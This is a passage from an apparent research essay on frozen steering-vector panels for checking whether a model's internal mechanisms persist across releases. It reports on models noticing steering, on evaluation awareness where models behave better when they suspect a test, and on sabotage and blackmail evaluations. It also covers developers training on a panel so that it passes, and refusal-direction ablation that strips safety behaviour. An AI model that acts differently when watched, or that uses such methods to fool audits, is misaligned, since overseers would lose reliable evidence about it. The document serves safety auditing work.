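The response is +20 for both versions, but steering replaced stereotypes in the old version, while in the new one it replaced irrelevant completions and left nearly all the stereotypes in place. A tester who recorded only the score would report no change in the response.

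Two evaluation frameworks measure the side effects of steering. *SteeringControl* (2025) scores both the behaviour a vector targets and behaviours it should not affect. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) checks whether a steered model keeps its general abilities, still refuses harmful requests and stays safe under adversarial prompts. A tester with a panel of 12 trait vectors already has most of the data for such a check. Scoring each steered answer for all 12 traits gives a 12-by-12 table for each version of the model. The diagonal holds the usual responses, which are each vector's effect on its own trait, and the other cells hold the side effects. Filling in the table takes more judging but no additional answers.

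Nguyen and colleagues checked whether their vector had made the cue more prominent, which could lead the model to rely on it more as well as mention it more. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the model chose the answer the cue pointed to 32% of the time without steering and 35% with it. Among those answers, the share that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The vector had mostly changed what the model disclosed, though accuracy also fell by 0.07.

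### Whether models notice steering

People who run steering tests usually assume that the model cannot tell when someone is altering its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether a vector for a concept, such as "London", had been added and to name the concept. The best model detected 95.5% of additions for concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of them correctly. None of the seven reported an added vector on unsteered prompts.

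Their theory predicts that detection depends on

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where α is the steering coefficient, v is the vector and Σ describes how activations normally vary. Along a single direction, this is the size of the push divided by the usual spread. A push is easier to detect when it is larger or when activations rarely vary in that direction. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a coefficient of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

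Without the special training, the same seven models reported between 0% and 8.1% of additions. But ordinary post-training can produce some detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) told models that a "thought" might have been injected and asked whether they detected one. The base version of Gemma3-27B answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection, so it wasn't detecting them. The chat version detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. Ablating the refusal direction raised the detection rate to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of unsteered trials, so the chat model seems able to detect some injections that it usually denies.

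A model can gain the ability to notice steering between two releases. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning could not tell injected from ordinary trials, but the checkpoint after DPO could, to a modest degree. Persona vectors also lost much of their effect at the DPO stage in the smaller OLMo-3-7B. Noticing may explain that loss, but the only evidence so far is that both changes occurred at the same training stage. Researchers did not ask the smaller model about steering. When they asked larger models only whether they noticed anything unusual, the models detected steering less often and gave more false alarms.

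Some apparent detection of steering is an artefact. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift explained all of the apparent detection. The same shift probably does not explain the results for Gemma3-27B. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B often detected, the difference between the two concepts triggered detection both when added and when subtracted 23.3% of the time. If detection were just a push along one "yes" direction, reversing the push should have stopped it.

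The larger models may not detect anything very specific. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) studied Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises the criticism that models detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common one.

### Whether noticing changes the response

For a version test, whether a model can report steering matters less than whether it behaves differently as a result. Rivera and Africa tested this by steering models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. They extracted separate vectors for the original and detection-trained versions of each model and matched the vectors' lengths.

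| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Steered to the wrong answer before | Steered to the wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that a steered model complies because it noticed the steering. The table gives little support to that idea, since Qwen 2.5 7B became one of the better models at detecting steering but its steering rate barely rose.

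Two causes other than detection seem more likely. The original models often became incoherent under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent but gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged Gemma, whose score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Testing a model fine-tuned for equally long on something unrelated to steering would help separate these effects from detection.

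A steering test needs an unsteered arm because two models can differ before either is steered. When Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with harmful requests, the detection-trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength. But without steering, it already complied with 23% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original. Steering therefore raised its compliance by only about 10 to 14 points more than it raised the original's.

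There is no good evidence yet that noticing steering makes a model resist it. But these models were trained to report steering, not to counteract it, and a model with a reason to hide a trait might respond differently when it notices steering.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steered models sometimes correct themselves. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability reasonably well with the steering still on.

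Such recoveries are rare. The model restarted 7.4% of its steered answers, and the new attempt was better than the first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered answers. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of their steered answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart and correct its answer, even if it does not sense the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had an unsteered copy of the model continue them. The copy restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison, and its restarts nearly always succeeded.

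The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how relevant its continuations were while the steering was on. The average was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to the steering.

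Recovery should usually have only a small effect on a version test. If 3.8% of answers recover, and each recovery changes a score by at most 100 points, the average moves by at most 3.8 points. The effect can be larger if the instructions change. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%, which could move the average by up to another 11 points with no change in the weights. Separately scoring the part of each answer before any restart would show whether recovery explains a changed response.

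Training can also make a model restart more often without making it much better at recovering. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that helped stayed the same.

### Training on the panel

Once a steering panel decides whether a release passes, a developer has a reason to train on it. The most direct way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

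L = task loss + γ × Σ [R(new, v) − R(old, v)]²

The sum runs over the vectors in the panel, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. A model trained this way will tend to pass whether or not its mechanisms have changed. In the earlier illustration, a steady response raised the odds that the mechanism had persisted by a factor of 9.5. If training on the panel raises the share of mechanism-replacing updates that pass from 10% to 90%, that factor drops to about 1.06.

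None of the studies discussed here tested this directly, but some come close. The penalty that Du and colleagues used to keep the refusal direction from drifting would also tend to preserve the response to a frozen vector. Other training aims for the opposite result. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), for example, trains models on simulated versions of the activations that jailbreak prompts produce, which could weaken the response to similar vectors. Developers can have good safety reasons for either kind of training, but a tester needs to know whether it was used before interpreting the result.

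Rivera and Africa's results suggest how far training on one set of vectors spreads to others. Their Gemma model detected 64% to 96% of additions when a new kind of vector had a cosine of about 0.7 or more to the kind used in training. It detected at most 9% when the cosine was below 0.3, and it detected no random directions. If training on a panel spreads in the same way, neither random vectors nor slightly altered copies of the panel's vectors would reveal it.

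A better safeguard is a second panel that the developer never sees. It should include vectors for the same traits that point in quite different directions, like the "evil" vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. If responses to the known panel are steady but responses to the hidden one have changed, the developer may have trained on the known panel, and its steady result is weak evidence that the model's internals are unchanged.

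## What the test adds to simpler checks, and who can run it

A hidden panel is useful only if someone other than the developer can run it, and few outsiders can. Customers who use the model through a text-only API can't steer it. Anyone who can alter the model's activations while it runs usually has the weights too, and can find out whether they changed by comparing two weight files, so most people who can run the test seem not to need it.

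This is a good objection if the only question is whether the model has changed. But a developer who has just updated a model already knows that, and may not know whether a particular mechanism still works. For example, the developer may need to check whether refusal still depends on the same direction, or whether subtracting a certain vector still stops the model from treating a conversation as a test. A steering-response test is best suited to questions about a specific mechanism after a known update. Simpler checks are useful for other questions, and for some of them they work better than steering could.

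| Check | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The weight file and the old file's hash | Any difference in the stored weights | Whether the difference matters, and anything outside the file |
| Test on sampled outputs | Text in, text out | A shift in how the model answers | The cause of the shift |
| Refusal-vector fingerprint | Activations | Descent from a known model | Most updates, by design |
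| Cosine between refusal directions | Activations of both versions | Movement of one direction at one layer | Changes in later layers |
| Activation differences | Activations of both versions | Topics or features that became more or less active | Whether they affect behaviour |
| Steering response | Activations, and the ability to alter them | A change in what a chosen direction does | Changes that the panel's vectors don't touch |

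### Hashes and tests on outputs

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, so no check is more sensitive to a change in the weights. A hash is too sensitive for many purposes, since it changes even if the weights are altered only to rotate the residual stream, which leaves the model's output the same.

The hash also covers only the weight file. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) lists control vectors, another name for steering vectors, among the ways a provider could silently change a model. Adding one while the model is running leaves the weight file, and therefore its hash, unchanged. A customer also can't confirm that the provider is using the hashed file to answer requests. Cryptographic proofs could confirm this in principle, but they are far too slow for language models. *Model Equality Testing*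 (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

Gao and colleagues propose a statistical test that needs only an API and a trusted sample of answers, either from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. The customer gives both models the same prompts several times and counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same token in the same position:

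distance = (average matches within the trusted answers) + (average matches within the API's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

If one model wrote both sets, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the distance averages zero. Suppose 50-token answers match in 6 positions on average within each set but only 5 across the sets. The distance is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. To judge whether a distance of 2 could be due to chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

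With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. They also ran it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

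The output test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia paragraphs. This weakens the case for steering as a way to reveal hidden changes. Even for the two Llama-2 versions with identical refusal rates, a few hundred sampled answers would almost certainly have shown a difference, because one version wrote much longer refusals. An output test probably detects most of the updates that a steering panel would flag, for much less money, but it doesn't show that refusal no longer depends on the old direction.

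After a known update, the output test will almost certainly find a change, so its result adds little. The distance between the outputs is only slightly more informative. On a set of programming problems, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much two services differed in accuracy.

Dima and colleagues instead compare features of the text, such as sentiment, vocabulary range and the use of words from psychological categories. They generated 4,400 texts with each of five OpenAI models and tested whether each feature had the same distribution in two models' texts. The method could tell models apart, and it also shows how the answers changed. But the experiment compared different models rather than successive versions of one model, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a small update or a control vector.

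### A fingerprint built to survive updates

One of the other checks also uses the refusal direction, but for nearly the opposite purpose. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) use it to identify which published model a new one was built from. At each layer, they compute the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts and scale the resulting vector to length 1. They then average the vectors from the middle layers to get the model's fingerprint, and compare fingerprints by cosine similarity.

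The fingerprints of modified models stayed close to those of the seven base models they came from:

| Modification | Cosine with the base model |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67–0.79 |

Independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01. In the main experiment, Xu and Sheng correctly matched all 76 derivative models to one of six possible families, though the wide gap in similarity made this fairly easy.

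One suggested rule for fingerprinting models treats any similarity above 0.2 as evidence of descent. By that rule, a quantised copy at 0.99 and a heavily fine-tuned one at 0.68 both count as descendants of the original, which is what someone tracing stolen models wants to know. A version test has to detect the changes, such as quantisation and fine-tuning, that a fingerprint is built to ignore.

The raw similarity might still serve as a rough alarm. It fell to about 0.5 in two models after someone deliberately broke their safety training. But Xu and Sheng also examined a distilled Llama model (one trained to imitate another model), and its similarity to four other descendants of the same Llama model was between 0.53 and 0.63. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging distillation would therefore only narrowly catch the tampered models, and two examples aren't enough to set one. Pruning, which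 deletes many of a model's weights to save computation, lowered the similarity to about 0.3 without any tampering.

### What a cosine between refusal directions leaves out

A developer who has both versions can extract a refusal direction from each and compute the cosine between them. Extraction is fast because the model only reads the prompts and doesn't generate text. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extracted directions from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in a minute or two on one graphics processor.

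The audit covered 20 fine-tuned models descended from four chat models. Each was scored on 15 benchmarks covering safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, and the results for the four areas were averaged. The cosine poorly predicted how much a model had lost. The rank correlation was about −0.23 across the 12 smallest models and at most about 0.3 in magnitude across all 20.

That average combines safety with general knowledge, and there is no obvious reason to expect the refusal direction to track general knowledge. Recalculating from their tables with the safety score alone gives a correlation of about −0.5 for the 12 smallest models. Among the eight from the Llama family it is −0.83, so a lower cosine went with a greater loss of safety there. Among the four Qwen models it is +0.8. Four models are too few for that figure to mean much, but the exceptions are large. The Qwen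 model with the lowest cosine (0.71) became 18 points safer, while one with a cosine of 0.97 lost 13 points. The cosine might be useful to a developer within one family after they have checked it against behaviour, but it fails as a general rule, as it did in the replay study.

An intervention could reveal changes in layers after the one where a direction is measured. The maker of one of the larger models had fine-tuned only layers 48 to 63 of Qwen3.5-27B to weaken its refusals, and Han and Takahashi measured the direction at layer 28. The cosine was 1.00, as it had to be, because nothing before layer 48 had changed. A vector added at layer 28 would pass through all the altered layers before reaching the output, so the steering response could reveal the change.

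A small Llama model that someone had edited to try to remove refusal also had a cosine of 1.00. The edit probably targeted a different direction from the one Han and Takahashi measured, because removing that one would have left the re-extracted direction at right angles to it. The edit may also have had little effect, since the safety score fell by only 1.9 points, though in that test every model had a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests. The choice of layer and token position could also shift the cosine by about 0.5 for several models.

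The same paper contains something close to a frozen-vector test on all these models. To try to restore the safety of each chat model's descendants, Han and Takahashi took directions from the original model and built a permanent push along them into the descendants' weights. They compared scores with and without the push. Among the 12 smallest models, those with a lower cosine tended to respond more, with a correlation of −0.40, which is the opposite of what we would expect if only drift mattered. A Llama model with a cosine of 0.18 gained 6.5 points on the four-area average, while one with a cosine of 0.98 lost 1.8.

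One explanation is that the models that had drifted furthest had usually lost the most, so they had more to regain. The push also used a separate direction for each layer, while the cosine was computed from a single direction. Either way, a developer can't tell from the cosine whether an old vector still works.

### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

A panel covers only the traits someone chose in advance. To look for others, a developer can run the same texts through both versions and compare the activations.

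Narrow fine-tuning is often easy to spot this way, even on unrelated texts. For a model trained on false tips about baking cakes, the average difference over the first few tokens of random web pages can be decoded into words such as "Cake" and "Culinary". In a trial on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, an AI agent that could see such differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 97% of them. An agent that could only question the models managed 12%, with ten times as many questions. However, mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace, so a broad update to a chat model may not leave such a readable one.

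Anthropic used a related method on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to find the features whose activity rose or fell most between post-training checkpoints. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, which suggests that the model associated those scenarios less with fiction. Using the same kind of search on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers had found a large increase in features related to being evaluated.

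Such a search can find a change that no panel would cover, but a more active feature may have no effect on behaviour. Frozen probes have a similar limit. A sensible order is to look at the differences first and then steer with whatever looks important. Work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, roughly followed this order.

### What developers and auditors do now

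Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with most major models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to use tools that examine a model's internals. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using the same general method and evaluations. For Opus 4.6, the researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting ordinary use, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They took some of the pairs from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a study of a model trained to behave differently when evaluated. They then steered Opus 4.6 away from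 each vector at every layer. As controls, they used vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

One of the four vectors had a clear effect. It came from a pair of sentences, one describing the assistant as undergoing a simulated test and the other as just having a conversation. Steering the model away from the test description reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three vectors had much smaller effects.

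This is close to a version test, but Anthropic compared a steered model with unsteered ones. It steered Opus 4.6 with vectors taken from that same model, and found that it misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 and less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. That helps in judging whether Opus 4.6 would be worse than models already in use if it didn't suspect a test. It doesn't show whether the vector had the same effect on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.5, which would require comparing the two models' responses to steering in the same version of the audit.

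The comparison would be worth making because the safety conclusion depends on the vector working. If the vector no longer suppressed a later model's recognition of tests, the steered model would behave as well as the unsteered one, and the audit would look reassuring for the wrong reason. Opus 4.6 already shows a mild form of this problem. In a blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing, but when the researchers interpreted the activations with another tool, they still found signs of evaluation awareness in many transcripts. The blackmail rate stayed near zero throughout, so it remains unclear how the model would behave if it fully believed the scenario was real.

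A steering recipe that works on one model may work better or worse on the next. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, applied one recipe to six small open models, using 200 prompts that the models strongly identified as tests. Steering changed the verdict from "test" to "real use" in 15.5% of cases in the least responsive model and 41% in the most responsive. The study compared different models, so the gap between successive versions of one model may well be smaller.

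Work on internals has since become routine at Anthropic. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on it, and Anthropic used the same techniques for the Opus 4.7 card nine days later. The need for this work has also grown, as Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, although Anthropic reports that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

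Outside auditors compare successive models mostly by their behaviour. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In a later round, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Auditors can't tell from those figures alone whether Opus 4.7 is less inclined to sabotage or better at recognising the test. It would help to steer each model away from evaluation awareness and check that the awareness fell.

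None of the work cited here describes a standing programme that applies a frozen panel to every release and reports the change in response, though a developer could be running one without publishing it. Anthropic has the vectors, controls and evaluations such a programme would need, and has used them on several models in a row.

### What a panel costs

The basic panel described earlier, with 12 vectors at one coefficient and 200 prompts, requires 5,000 answers per model version. A fuller panel would use three coefficients, add ablation, and also run the re-extracted and realigned vectors.

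| Part of the panel, on the new version | Arms | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 200 |
| Frozen vectors added at three coefficients | 36 | 7,200 |
| Random vectors added at three coefficients | 36 | 7,200 |
| Frozen vectors ablated | 12 | 2,400 |
| Control directions ablated | 12 | 2,400 |
| Re-extracted and realigned vectors, added and ablated | 96 | 19,200 |
| Total | 193 | 38,600 |

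The reference version needs only the first five rows, which total 19,400 answers, and the tester can reuse those answers until the software or the prompts change. Re-extracting 12 persona vectors might take another 2,400 answers, assuming 20 questions, five phrasings and two opposite instructions per vector.

At 300 tokens per answer, the full panel generates about 11.6 million tokens on the new version. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second would finish it in a little over an hour and a half, and the basic panel in under 13 minutes. Judging the answers adds further compute, but the total is trivial for a company that trains large models. The output test needs only 250 answers of 50 tokens each from the model it is checking, so even the basic panel generates 120 times as much text.

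Most of the work in running the full panel comes from its last row, and a tester can usually avoid much of it by running the extra vectors only where the frozen response has changed. If three of the 12 vectors fail, the last row shrinks from 19,200 answers to 4,800. Using the cosine to decide which vectors to run would save more work but is riskier, because it would have skipped the Qwen model with the altered late layers.

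### Ways for outsiders to run it

Anyone can run a panel on a model with published weights. Auditors have already repeated Anthropic's steering experiment on the open model GLM-5. Closed models are harder for outsiders to check, and not only with steering. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal testing set-ups or configurations that public APIs don't offer.

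A developer could run an auditor's panel on its own machines and return the steered and unsteered answers. The auditor could keep the panel hidden until the weights were final. But the auditor would still have to trust that the developer ran the right model and applied the vectors.

Alternatively, a developer could give auditors a restricted API that accepts a vector along with each prompt. An auditor could then steer the model without holding its weights and use the test for its original purpose, checking for unannounced changes. The auditor could also apply the output test of Gao and colleagues to the steered answers. If the ordinary answers matched an earlier sample but the steered ones didn't, something inside the model or its software would have changed without showing in normal use. The developer would have to guard this API, because anyone who could add a vector could also subtract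 the refusal direction.
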